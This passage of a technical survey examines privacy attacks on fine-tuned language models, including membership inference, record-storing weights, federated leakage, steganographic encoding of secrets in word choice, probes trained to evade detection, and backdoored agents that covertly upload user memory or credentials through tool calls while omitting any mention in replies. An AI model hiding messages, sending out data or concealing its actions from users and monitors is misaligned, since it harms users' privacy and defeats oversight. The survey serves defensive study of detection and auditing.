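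Results for LoRA adapters differ widely. In Rashid and colleagues' test on identifiers, the attack raised the true positive rate only from 7.4% to 10.6%, at a 1% false positive rate. At the same false positive rate, Wen and colleagues found a rise from 2.0% to 32.6%. Liu and colleagues, testing on PubMed, found a rise from 0.38% to 22.35% at a much stricter 0.01%. The length of training probably explains part of the difference. Rashid and colleagues made at most five passes over the data and stopped early to avoid overfitting, while Liu and colleagues made twenty. A LoRA adapter seems to give real protection when training is brief, but much less when it is longer.

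### Weights that store single records

Feng and Tramèr prepare individual units of the network to store one training record each. A unit takes an input x, such as the numbers that represent a piece of text, and computes

$$h=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)$$

where w is a list of weights and b a single number, the bias. When a record makes h positive, a training step with learning rate η changes the weights and the bias by

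$$\Delta w=-\eta\,g\,x,\qquad \Delta b=-\eta\,g$$

Here g is the rate at which the loss changes with h. The changes in w and b both contain the factor −ηg, so dividing the change in w by the change in b leaves x, the record itself. If x is (3, 5) and the bias changes by −0.2, the weights change by (−0.6, −1.0), and the division gives back (3, 5). The publisher already knows the starting values of w and b, so it needs only the final ones to recover the record.

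In ordinary training, thousands of later steps change the same weights and mix the records together. Feng and Tramèr choose the starting values so that the first record to activate a unit also pushes it down so far that it stays at zero from then on. This works if the model misclassifies the record at that moment, which the design makes very likely when there are many categories (about 98% with 50 categories).

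Feng and Tramèr recovered whole questions almost word for word from a BERT model that sorts questions into 50 types, and recognisable grey versions of photographs from an image model. Each experiment yielded a few dozen records at most. The image model's accuracy was only 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary version, though they expect that a larger model could make up for the loss. They tested only full fine-tuning, and only on classifiers, which choose a category instead of writing text.

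*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that generate text. Its attack, NeuroImprint, targets federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without exchanging their records. A central server sends the model to each participant, the participants train it on their own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. Hospitals might choose this arrangement because patients' letters never leave the building. Here the server is the attacker, and it supplies an adapter with thousands of prepared units. Each unit is meant to change only once, in response to one record, and the same division then recovers that record. Encryption that shows the server only the combined changes doesn't prevent this, because the server can give the other participants adapters that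 hardly change.

Shi and colleagues say in their summary that they recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning records, though their individual results range from 53% to 80%. For questions about electronic medical records, the range was 69% to 80%. The copies were nearly exact when the participants trained with the simplest optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but only approximate with AdamW, which most people use for language models. In one published example, many small words were wrong but the names of the places a singer had visited were correct.

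The recovery rate evidently includes rough copies. For mathematics problems on GPT-2 with AdamW, the rate was 65%, but the average similarity in meaning between copy and original was only 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. Copies of the medical questions were closer, at 0.77 to 0.85. At that quality, an attacker could probably tell what a patient was suffering from, but the dose of a drug could be wrong.

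The server also needs sample text to set up the units. In tests on medical records, the attack recovered 58% to 65% of the records with general-knowledge questions as the sample, and 53% to 57% with consumer health questions. These figures don't support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that samples from the same field work better. If general text is good enough, a server operator with no medical data could carry out the attack. A participant who inspected the adapter would have a fair chance of noticing something unusual, because many rows of its weights are identical. The adapter also uses a non-standard activation function (the function that decides when a unit responds), so the participants presumably have to run code that the server supplies.

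### Code that comes with the weights

Li and colleagues, writing in April 2026, go further and put the whole attack in code. To load many models, the user has to run program files that come with the model and define its architecture. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face require this. They argue that training locally is therefore not necessarily secure, since an organisation may fine-tune on a computer with no internet connection and still run a stranger's code on its private records.

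In the attack by Li and colleagues, code looks for strings formatted like phone numbers, email addresses or similar identifiers while the victim trains the model, and makes the model memorise them. No data is sent out during training. The attacker extracts the identifiers later, by querying the finished model when the victim offers it as a service. In a test on patients' questions to doctors, the attack recovered all of the roughly 400 invented identifiers that had been added. It recovered more than 98% of the secrets planted in emails and program code. Success fell sharply as the number of secrets grew. The attack code passed the automated checks that the researchers tried.

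These figures are for one model with 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues write that the attack works equally well on others, but the table that should show this contains placeholders instead of numbers. Even so, the result shows that identifiers are at greater risk than overfitting alone would suggest. They are hard to extract from a model that has merely overfitted, but the attack's code can pick them out and make the model memorise them. Loading the same weights with a trusted library's own code, where possible, prevents this attack entirely but does not protect against anything hidden in the weights.

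### What the attacker needs

| Work | Before the fine-tuning | After the fine-tuning | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The records to test | Queries that return probabilities | Whether each record was in the data |
| Liu and colleagues | Similar text | Queries that return probabilities | Whether a record was in the data, and some text |
| Rashid and colleagues | The records, or their opening words | Queries that return probabilities, or only text for extraction | Whether each record was in the data, and how some continue |
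| Feng and Tramèr | A rough idea of the data | The finished weights | Whole records |
| Shi and colleagues | Sample text and control of the server | The participants' combined changes | Whole records, exact or approximate |
| Li and colleagues | Control of the model's code | Queries that return only text | Identifiers in expected formats |

An attacker cannot run the loss-based tests on a chat service that returns only text. Partial restrictions are less effective. When Wen and colleagues let the attacker see only the five most probable tokens at each step, the true positive rate on personal identifiers fell from 87.4% to 44.8%. If an organisation shares neither the weights nor access to the model, only the federated attack remains possible, because in that attack the attacker already takes part in the training.

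The firm that makes a summariser of medical letters and uploads it to a hub is the most exposed, because anyone who downloads the model can read every weight and compute the loss on any record. A dishonest publisher of the base model can therefore get full access by downloading the summariser. The patients at risk are those whose letters the firm used as training examples. The clinic's own patients are safe from these attacks unless the clinic fine-tunes the model again.

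### Differential privacy with an untrusted base model

Differential privacy limits membership inference directly. If the set S in its definition is the set of results that lead the attacker to answer "member", the definition becomes

$$\text{true positive rate}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false positive rate}+\delta$$

At a false positive rate of 0.01% and a δ of 0.00001, an ε of 1 keeps the true positive rate below 0.03%, while an ε of 8 allows almost 30%. Trainers have still accepted values like 8 because known attacks fell far short of the limit. The limit assumes a worst case in which certain weights change noticeably only if one particular record is present, and the attacker sees every step of the training. Ordinary models don't have weights that respond this way to a single record, and ordinary attackers see only the finished model.

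Feng and Tramèr show that a publisher can build the worst case for differential privacy into the base model. They prepared a unit that responds only to one chosen record, so that the record's whole permitted influence falls on a few known weights. The attacker then compares the model's output scores for that record before and after fine-tuning. For a small image model and values of ε from 1 to 8, the calculated leakage came close to the theoretical limit, even for an attacker who could only query the finished model. The privacy guarantee held, but without the safety margin that people had counted on, so anyone who fine-tunes a base model from an untrusted source should assume that leakage could reach the limit set by ε.

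Differential privacy stopped extraction almost completely in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with their backdoor. Li and colleagues report that an ε of 5 cut their recovery rate to zero, although their abstract lists differential privacy among the defences they can bypass. (They also mention that malicious code could switch the protection off, but they didn't test this.) These results seem to conflict with how little a loose guarantee promises, but the protection depends on how easily an attacker could guess the information anyway. Suppose a ten-digit phone number occurs in only one record. A blind guess has one chance in ten billion of being right. An ε of 8 can raise that by a factor of about 3,000, which still leaves it tiny, and a δ of 0.00001 adds at most one chance in 100,000. But if the attacker could already guess a patient's diagnosis one time in a hundred, a factor of 3,000 is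 no limit at all. A loose guarantee can therefore protect a phone number well but do very little to hide that someone was a patient at an HIV clinic.

In a result that looks worse, Liu and colleagues found that their altered model still exposed three email addresses from the Enron data at an ε of 0.05, which is extremely strict, while an ordinary model exposed none. They count an address as exposed if the model rated it, by a statistical estimate, as more probable than practically any other string of the same length. They don't report that the model wrote the addresses out. The attacker also had a copy of the victim's emails in which only the phone numbers and addresses were masked, and had trained the base model on it. At that ε, a single email can hardly have made any difference, so the addresses probably occurred in many emails, or the masked copy contained enough clues, such as names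 in signatures. Differential privacy doesn't protect against leaks of either kind. A hospital that publishes notes with the names removed, and later fine-tunes a downloaded model on the originals, could give an attacker the same advantage.

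## A fine-tuned model that hides private text in ordinary answers

The summaries a clinic sends out can leak its patients' details even if it never fine-tunes a model and so isn't exposed to the attacks on training data. The models that Meier and colleagues fine-tuned encode part of their input in their choice of words, and anyone who knows the code can recover it from the finished text. This is a form of steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside something that looks innocent.

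Keeping the clinic's computer offline doesn't prevent the leak, because the clinic sends out the text. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the model needs no tools, unlike an agent that sends stored data away. But the attacker has to see the exact output. Meier and colleagues suggest that an attacker could read a company's published reports or email someone who uses the model to write replies. Summaries of medical letters are not public, so a dishonest fine-tuner would have to receive them or get copies from someone who does.

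### One bit per token

A language model usually has several good options for its next token, such as "ill" or "unwell" when describing a patient. Suppose an attacker divides the model's vocabulary into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. If the model picks each token from the group that matches the next bit of a secret, the text encodes the secret at one bit per token. Anyone who knows the groups can recover the secret by looking up each token.

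Encoding a secret with N equally likely values takes at least $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up. The last 120 years contain about 43,800 possible dates of birth, and log₂ 43,800 is about 15.4, so at one bit per token a date of birth takes 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen English words. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values and takes 34 tokens. Meier and colleagues used a less compact code, with eight bits per character. With that code, a date written as eight digits would take 64 tokens and the phone number 80, which still fits into a paragraph.

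The experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Ministral. The secrets were strings of four lowercase letters, encoded in 32 bits. Only 456,976 such strings exist, so the 32 tokens carry slightly under 19 bits of information. Each prompt contained a labelled secret, an everyday request and an instruction never to mention the secret. The models learned from answers whose wording already encoded the secrets, and afterwards they produced such answers without outside control over their word choice.

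### How often the whole secret gets through

In Meier and colleagues' detailed results, the model transmitted 87.4% of new secrets in full when the prompts had appeared in training, but only 56.1% when the prompts were also new. Their abstract reports 87% accuracy for 32-bit secrets on "held-out" prompts, which suggests prompts the model has never seen, but the term must refer to the combination of prompt and secret. The table shows the percentage of new secrets transmitted without a single wrong bit.

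| Model | Prompts seen in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, full fine-tuning | 87.4 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3, adapter | 89.9 | 26.7 |
| Ministral, full fine-tuning | 78.0 | 59.7 |
| Ministral, adapter | 65.9 | 15.2 |

The second column seems the better guide for the clinic, especially if the fine-tuner distributes an adapter. Meier and colleagues consider the first column more realistic because an attacker knows what task the model is for. That is a fair point, but a clinic's prompts also contain the letters, which are always new.

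In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) tested models on summarising Wikipedia passages, a task closer to the clinic's. With the original code, their 8-billion-parameter models transmitted 36% to 75% of new secrets in full. A 70-billion-parameter model transmitted 9%, though it had far less training data. Models that had learned the code on everyday requests transmitted only 0% to 5% when summarising Wikipedia passages. An attacker apparently has to train on the kind of text the victim will use, which is easy for someone who offers a medical summariser.

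An attacker can recover a secret more reliably from several answers that carry it. When Meier and colleagues combined three such answers by taking a majority vote on each bit, they recovered at least 97% of secrets in full from the fully fine-tuned models. If a clinic used the model to write to a family doctor, a specialist and an insurer about the same patient, someone who obtained all three letters could do the same.

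These experiments differ from a real leak mainly in that the secret was always labelled. When Meier and colleagues surrounded it with a long unrelated text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. At 71%, a 32-bit secret would almost never arrive intact. Accuracy also fell to between 80% and 89% for secrets of 40 to 64 bits, because the models had trained only on 32-bit secrets. Meier and colleagues expect more varied training to help with both problems, which is plausible. But neither they nor Westphal and colleagues tested whether a model can find a patient's name and diagnosis in a letter and conceal both.

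### Lower quality and odd spelling

Restricting a model's choice of words lowers its performance on some tests. The fully fine-tuned Llama model lost 11.3% on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and BBH, and almost nothing on two others. The largest losses were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about form, such as a required word count. Llama lost up to 19.4% on IFEval, and Ministral lost up to 55.3%. This makes sense, because a task that dictates the wording leaves the model fewer word choices for encoding hidden text.

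Westphal and colleagues found that training models only to hide secrets with the original code lowered their average score on four other tests by 18 to 32 percentage points. When the training also included ordinary examples, models with adapters lost about 5 points and transmitted secrets at least as often. A fine-tuner could probably hide the remaining loss, since a model that has also learned to summarise medical letters may do so better than the original, and the clinic has no version without the code to compare it with.

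People could usually identify the altered models' answers in Meier and colleagues' experiment, which doesn't support the researchers' claim that the models can also evade human detection. Three annotators compared pairs of answers, one from the altered model and one from the original, and their majority verdict picked out the altered model's answer 86% of the time for Ministral and 91% for Llama. When they judged single answers, half of which came from an altered model, the majority was right 80% of the time for Ministral and 79% for Llama. The giveaways included odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared when the natural token was in the wrong group.

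The annotators knew that some answers came from an altered model. Meier and colleagues argue that ordinary users would be less suspicious, and they are probably right that a doctor who saw a stray capital letter would blame poor software. But they didn't test readers who hadn't been warned. The experiment shows only that people who know what to look for usually find it, at least in these early versions.

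### Rewording the text or retraining the model

The code depends on exact tokens, so rewording the output damages the message. Each replaced token has an even chance of landing in the wrong group, and an added or deleted token shifts every bit after it. Meier and colleagues call paraphrasing an effective defence for this reason, although they didn't run a paraphraser on the outputs. They also found that a model that repeats its secret throughout a long answer can still transmit it if someone changes part of the text, so a light edit may not be enough. Llama still got about 96% of the bits right in the third repetition.

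Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested automatic rewriting against a different code, in which the choice between synonyms carries the message. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but led the system to rewrite 35 of 104 answers that contained no hidden message. If these results carry over, a clinic that wants this protection should reword every summary. It would then have to trust a second model not to change a dose or a drug name, or hide messages of its own.

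Ordinary fine-tuning also erased the code. After about 1,500 clean examples, the share of correct bits in the models of Meier and colleagues fell from 96% to 65%, and no secret could be recovered in full. After 7,000, it was 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoor that extracts training queries is much more durable, presumably because a customer's data never contain its trigger. This code has no trigger and affects every answer, so every ordinary example trains the model to stop using it. A clinic that uses the summariser without fine-tuning it further doesn't get this protection.

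### Why comparing texts is not enough

The traditional way to find hidden messages is to look for text that differs statistically from normal text. This works poorly for a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning is supposed to change how the model writes. A model fine-tuned to summarise medical letters will write differently from its base model whether or not it hides anything.

Westphal and colleagues also proved that a code can require very little change. Suppose the base model gives its two likeliest tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and all the others share the remaining 0.2. If the secret calls for the second token, the altered model has to make it at least as likely as the first. The smallest change that achieves this gives both tokens a probability of about 0.397 and raises the others to about 0.205 in total. The KL divergence from the original distribution is then

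$$0.3974\ln\frac{0.3974}{0.5}+0.3974\ln\frac{0.3974}{0.3}+0.2052\ln\frac{0.2052}{0.2}\approx 0.026$$

With two groups, the most likely token is already in the right group about half the time, so the average minimum change is only about 0.013. The example is a favorable case for the attacker because the required token was already the second most likely. The models that Westphal and colleagues trained changed by more than this minimum, but mostly by no more than models often change under heavy fine-tuning.

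An investigator could also try to break the code. Westphal and colleagues found that standard classifiers could learn the original code perfectly, but they also built versions that are much harder for an outsider to decode. Failing to decode the summaries therefore wouldn't show that they contain no hidden text.

### Reading the secret from the model's activations

Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The last layer's activations determine the next token, so if a model hides a secret in its wording, those activations must contain information about the secret. An unaltered model that has read the same secret doesn't need that information in its last layer if it is writing about something else. Westphal and colleagues used this difference to detect the altered models.

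The researchers used probes, which are simple statistical models that learn to predict something from activations. They put 1,000 made-up secrets into prompts, recorded the activations while the model answered, and trained probes on 80% of the cases. They tested how well the probes recovered the secret on the other 20%, then repeated the process with the base model. An investigator who knows the code can train probes to predict the individual bits. For most versions of the attack, these probes were right 95% to 100% of the time at the last layer, compared with about 60% for the base model.

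An investigator who doesn't know the code can train a probe to predict a list of numbers that represents the letters of the secret. Cosine similarity measures how close the prediction u is to the true list v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.51 in one Llama model with an adapter, compared with 0.18 in the base model. The probes usually worked even when Westphal and colleagues scrambled the message so that nobody could decode it from the text. Fully fine-tuned Ministral models were harder to tell apart from the base model.

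The investigator needs the model's weights, which the clinic has, the base model for comparison, and a good guess about what sort of information the model conceals. Testing a summariser raises a further difficulty that didn't arise in these experiments, where the requests had nothing to do with the secret. Even a summariser with no backdoor has to carry a patient's name and diagnosis to its last layer to write them down, so finding them there isn't evidence of concealment. A fair test would use details from the letter that the summary should leave out, such as the patient's phone number.

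### A test set for models that escape the probes

Probes can also reveal other kinds of backdoor, but an attacker can prepare for them. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested five altered models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with two types of probe, a linear one and a small neural network. It counted a model as detected only if the secret was unusually readable at every layer checked. At least one type of probe detected each model. After further training, neither type detected any of the five, although the models still transmitted 58% to 79% of new secrets in full.

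The secret must still be somewhere in the activations, or the model couldn't transmit it. Westphal and colleagues argue that such a model mixes the secret with incidental details of the prompt's phrasing. For example, one number in the activations might equal a bit of the secret under one kind of phrasing and the opposite of that bit under another. If the phrasing varies at random, guessing the bit from that number alone is no more accurate than chance. But if the investigator keeps the phrasing fixed, the number always equals the bit or always equals its opposite, and a probe can learn which.

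Their proof makes this precise under idealised assumptions. Let H(S) be the uncertainty about the secret in bits, H(N) the uncertainty that remains about the phrasing, and δ the uncertainty about the secret that remains for someone who decodes the output. In simplified form, the part of the activations that carries the content of the answer must give away something about the secret if

$$H(N)<H(S)-\delta$$

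They then built a test set in which every prompt uses the same sentence and only the topic changes. As they replaced varied prompts with these, the secret became readable again, and with enough of them, both types of probe detected all five models. The models still transmitted 52% to 77% of secrets in full, so the test had not disabled the code.

When Westphal and colleagues changed only the secret in the prompt, the probes could recover much of it even from the unmodified base models. A probe's result is therefore informative only when compared with the same test on a model known to be clean. Both papers use the unmodified base model as that baseline. A model fine-tuned for the same task without being trained to hide text would be a better baseline, because fine-tuning might by itself make some details easier to recover.

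It is also unclear how long the new test will work. The five models were trained to evade probes on varied prompts, but not on the test's fixed sentence. An attacker who expects the test could add that sentence to the training. The proof suggests that hiding would then be harder, but it doesn't rule out evading a particular probe. Westphal and colleagues present their results as a study of one narrow scenario.

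### Leaks that nobody planted

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues showed in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (November 2026) that a model can reveal a secret this way without being trained to. They gave an unmodified Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters a four-digit PIN, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for lists of random numbers. Everything a model reads slightly changes the probabilities of what it writes, so each PIN leaves a faint statistical trace in the lists. An attacker who has the same weights and knows the wording of the instructions can calculate how probable the lists would be under each of the 10,000 possible PINs, then choose the PIN that makes them most probable.

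This method identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly from about 20 lists per PIN, and placed 36 among its top five guesses. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already removed every list that contained the PIN or a close variant. The effect was weaker in two other models, with one of six PINs found in one model and none of six in the other. It disappeared when the task left the model almost no choice about what to write.

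Other researchers found similar leaks in large commercial models, using only the text of the answers. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a decoder that recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, apparently because the model avoids writing a number it has to protect. They also inferred from routine messages whether the model's stored notes on a user included particular facts, such as a health condition. In a test on a single user's profile, the decoder correctly flagged 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly flagged about 32% of those that were not. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a story. Given two stories, a second model could pick the one that matched the word up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Short jokes did not leak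 the word. A summary gives a model less freedom in what it writes than a story or a list of random numbers, so it may leak less, but none of these experiments used medical summaries.

These results make it harder to prove that someone planted a leak. An expert might show that a clinic's summaries are statistically related to details they don't mention, but the same might be true of summaries from a model that nobody tampered with. Probe results have a similar problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read the first digit of the PIN from the unmodified Qwen model's activations with 97.8% accuracy, so a readable secret is evidence of tampering only if it is clearly more readable than in a clean model under the same conditions.

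A planted code differs from an accidental leak in ways an investigator can test. It is far more efficient, since a single 32-token answer can carry a whole four-letter secret, while the accidental leak took about 20 lists of ten numbers to reveal a PIN about half the time. A planted code also follows a fixed rule, so its reader only needs to know which group each token belongs to. An attacker exploiting an accidental leak has to model the behaviour of a particular system.

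The best evidence would therefore be the decoding rule itself. If an expert states a rule in advance and uses it to recover the correct 32-bit secret from a new summary, the odds of a coincidence are about one in four billion. Stating it in advance matters because there are so many ways to divide a vocabulary that a long enough search will always find one that fits a few old summaries. An expert could look for the rule in some of the summaries and test it on the rest, or test it on new summaries generated from letters about invented patients.

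Even proof that a model contains a code doesn't identify who planted it, but it narrows the list of suspects. In Meier and colleagues' experiments, further training on a few thousand ordinary examples destroyed the code. If the fine-tuner trained the clinic's summariser on several thousand clean letters and the summariser contains a working code, that code is unlikely to have come from the publisher's base model. Suspicion would then fall on the fine-tuner or whoever supplied the letters, unless attackers have since found a way to make such codes survive further training.

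## Fine-tuned agents that send out stored user data

An agent can send a user's data directly to a dishonest fine-tuner, whereas a fine-tuner whose model hides text in a summary still has to obtain the summary. The model in an agent only writes text, but some of that text is tool calls, each specifying a tool and its input. The agent software reads the call, runs the tool with the user's permissions and adds the result to the context. The model then writes another call or an answer, and most users read only the answer.

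Zhang and Pei call their attack Back-Reveal. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, uploads it to a hub as a specialist assistant and runs a server that poses as a search service. The person who downloads the model connects it to online search and to a memory of earlier conversations. When a conversation turns to certain topics, the model reads stored information about the user, such as name, location and contact details, and sends it to the attacker's server inside what looks like a search request. It then answers the user's question properly.

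### Memory and search together

Neither the memory tool nor the search tool is suspicious by itself. A personal assistant should read its notes on a user before it answers, and looking things up is one of the main reasons to connect a model to the internet. With both tools, though, a backdoor can send the stored details straight to the attacker. Without memory, it could send only what is in the current conversation, although for a clinic that might be a whole letter. Without outbound search, it would have to hide the data in its answers, and the attacker would have to see them. Running the model on the user's own computer doesn't prevent the leak, because the search tool still contacts outside servers.

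Zhang and Pei add that users approve a tool as a whole, not each request it makes. Someone who allows web search typically doesn't see which addresses the agent contacts or what it sends them.

The clinic's summariser can't leak data this way because it has no tools, but an assistant that stores patient information between visits and looks up drug interactions could.

### Topics as triggers

Zhang and Pei's triggers were combinations of one to five words that people in a particular field commonly use. An odd phrase works only if someone gets it into the model's input, and it stands out to anyone who later reads the conversation. With common words, users bring up the topic on their own, and an investigator finds a normal question followed by a helpful answer. The choice of topic also determines who the victims are, since an assistant for people caring for relatives with dementia will mostly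 attract people who ask about dementia.

A trigger topic is easier to guess than a rare trigger phrase because the model's description on the hub names its field. A tester who asked the model a few hundred realistic questions from that field and recorded every tool call would have a good chance of setting off the backdoor.

Zhang and Pei ran tests in livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and AI coursework. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (20 billion). For each configuration, they asked 1,000 questions that contained a trigger and 5,000 general ones. They counted an activation only if the model read the memory and then sent a request to the attacker's server. The table gives the lowest and highest results, in percent.

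| Words in the trigger | Activation on triggered questions | False activation on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6 | 0.8–1.2 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8 | 0.1 |

An assistant's field made almost no difference to how reliably it leaked user data. The medical assistant leaked about as reliably as the one for livestreamers. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell by less than 1%.

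The general questions came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, so the last column shows how rarely the backdoor would affect someone outside the field. It gives little indication of how often the backdoor would affect carers, the model's intended users, when they ask about dementia without using the trigger words.

Even rare false activations could help a tester. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing at least one in 1,000 general questions is

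$$1-0.997^{1000}\approx 0.95$$

if the questions are independent. At 0.1% it is about 63%. The tester would have to look at the tool calls, though, because the answers would seem fine.

### Filters that check the wrong direction

Many systems filter search results before the model reads them. A reranker sorts the results by relevance and passes on only the top few. NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, two widely available safety tools, can scan the results for suspicious instructions. Zhang and Pei tested whether replies from the attacker's server would get past these filters. They used seven rerankers, then an eighth they had not used in their preparations.

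Replies that contained relevant information and nothing objectionable almost always got through, at 99.2% with NeMo Guardrails and 98.8% with LLM Guard. When replies openly asked for personal details, only 66.1% got past the rerankers, and the two tools cut that to 40.3% and 27.1%, respectively. Less direct wording raised the last two figures to 86.7% and 81.2%.

The filters are of some use against a clumsy attacker, but they all check what comes back from the server, after the user's details have already left. Even a filter that blocked every reply would not stop the first leak. The percentages measure how well an attacker can influence the rest of the conversation. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that the filters don't inspect outgoing requests. They recommend checking those requests and restricting what the tools can reach, but they tested neither.

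### Why a longer conversation leaks more

Users tell an assistant more as a conversation goes on, so a later request can include details added to memory since the last one. The attacker's replies also enter the model's context as search results and can lead the assistant to ask for missing details. Because the topic stays in the conversation, the backdoor can activate again even if the user's next message doesn't mention that topic.

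In one of Zhang and Pei's worked examples, an invented user asks about their mother, who has Alzheimer's disease. By the third turn, the user has disclosed their home city, their mother's insurance, their family situation, their working hours and an email address. The assistant is now asking about power of attorney. A helpful adviser might ask all of these questions. Much of the information is about the mother, who has never used the assistant.

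Zhang and Pei didn't measure how much leaks over a whole conversation. They estimated it for a profile of ten details, assuming that each successful turn reveals two new ones and that the user answers every question. The chance of success in one turn is the activation rate times the share of replies that pass the filters. With LLM Guard this is

$$q=0.97\times 0.812\approx 0.79$$

One turn would then reveal about 1.6 details on average. Zhang and Pei estimate about 7.8 after five turns, which is roughly what five independent attempts would give (5 × 2 × 0.79 = 7.9). But the formula they print assumes that one failed turn ends the leak, and it gives a lower figure:

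$$2\,(q+q^2+q^3+q^4+q^5)\approx 5.2$$

Their estimates for less cooperative users don't fit this formula either. If there is a one-half chance at each turn that the user continues and the topic persists, they expect 2.6 details after five turns, but the formula gives 1.3. Under either calculation, five turns with a cooperative user still reveal three to five times as much as one turn.

The limit of two details per turn exists because the memory in this set-up starts with only two. An assistant that someone has used for months may already hold the user's whole profile and could send it the first time the backdoor is activated. Later turns would matter less for that user than for a new one.

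### Agents that take passwords and keys

Earlier agent backdoors mostly made the agent do something harmful immediately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises one of the first, BadAgent, which made agents download malicious software or buy a product of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%. Deployers therefore cannot rely on further fine-tuning to remove such a backdoor from a downloaded agent, even though it erased the hidden-text code of Meier and colleagues.

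In *SilentCall*, researchers at the company Armada trained agents that behave normally until a chosen year. From then on, the agents follow the tool call the user needs with a second one that uploads the user's passwords and access keys. Unlike a model triggered by a topic, one triggered by a date passes every test before that date unless the tester changes the date it is given. Once the date arrives, the backdoor activates for all users at once.

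The researchers used two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests and on no more than 0.6% of ordinary ones. None of the replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the same call and its result to the unaltered base model, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuning caused the omission. This required no separate training, because the replies in the training data never referred to the extra call.

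An attacker can do even more with a coding agent, because it can run commands on a developer's machine. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, planted backdoors in two open-weight models and tested them with three coding agents. The trigger is in something the agent reads while it works, such as a file, and the payload is a command of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some of the altered models also did better than the originals on standard tests, which would give developers a reason to choose them.

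Microsoft warned about the same kind of attack in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*. Their warning covers firms that unknowingly train on poisoned data as well as those that download a poisoned model.

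Of these attacks, only Back-Reveal was built to take personal data. The method is easy to adapt, since a model that has learned to add one tool call can learn to add another, whatever the call contains. Stolen credentials can also harm privacy more than a stolen profile. The password to a clinic's record system gives access to every patient's files, whereas an assistant's memory describes one user and perhaps a few relatives.

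### Catching the call before it runs

*SilentCall* presents a monitor that inspects each tool call before the agent software runs it. A small classifier first looks at the call alone. If it rates the call as critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, which would be about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but it wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones.

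All the malicious calls in this test were the same command, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor detects that command in many different conversations. The command was also easy to suspect, because few requests justify uploading credentials. A search request that follows a question about dementia looks reasonable, and so does reading the memory first. To catch a leak this way, a monitor would have to examine what the search request contains. Nobody has yet tested this monitor on Back-Reveal.

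The researchers also found signs of the backdoor in the models themselves. When they made the models choose words much more randomly than usual, the models made the hidden call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. Models fine-tuned on clean data never made it in 12,000 trials. The poisoned models' weights had also moved further from the base model's than clean fine-tuning would explain, but detecting this requires training a clean model by the same method for comparison. Benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety didn't reveal the backdoor.

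### What the records can prove

A backdoored agent has to make a tool call to send data out. The agent software must read the call to run it, so it can also log it. The request then crosses a network, where a firewall or another device can record it independently. In contrast, hiding text in a summary that a clinic already meant to send causes no extra event, and every log shows an ordinary letter going to its usual recipient.

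A complete log is also easier to interpret than a suspicious text. An expert needs the decoding rule to prove that a summary hides something, but a logged request contains the data itself, perhaps in a simple encoding, as well as the time and destination. An investigator can use these to work out whose data was sent out and whom to warn. The destination may help identify the attacker, although people can rent servers under false names.

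Comparison with a clean model also works better for detecting uploads than for detecting leaks through wording. Even unmodified models can give away a secret through their wording, but in the *SilentCall* tests, neither the base models nor the models fine-tuned on clean data made the malicious call in any of 1,000 triggered requests. An unexplained upload is therefore much stronger evidence of tampering than unusual wording.

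The log alone may not show whether the instruction to send out data came from the weights, because a prompt injection in a web page can also make a clean agent send it. If the agent sent the data before reading any outside text, an injection is unlikely. Otherwise, an investigator can replay the conversation with the base model in a closed environment. If the base model ignores the outside text and the fine-tuned model acts on it, the fault is probably in the fine-tuning. If both models try to send the data and the text contains no instruction to do so, suspicion falls on the base model's publisher.

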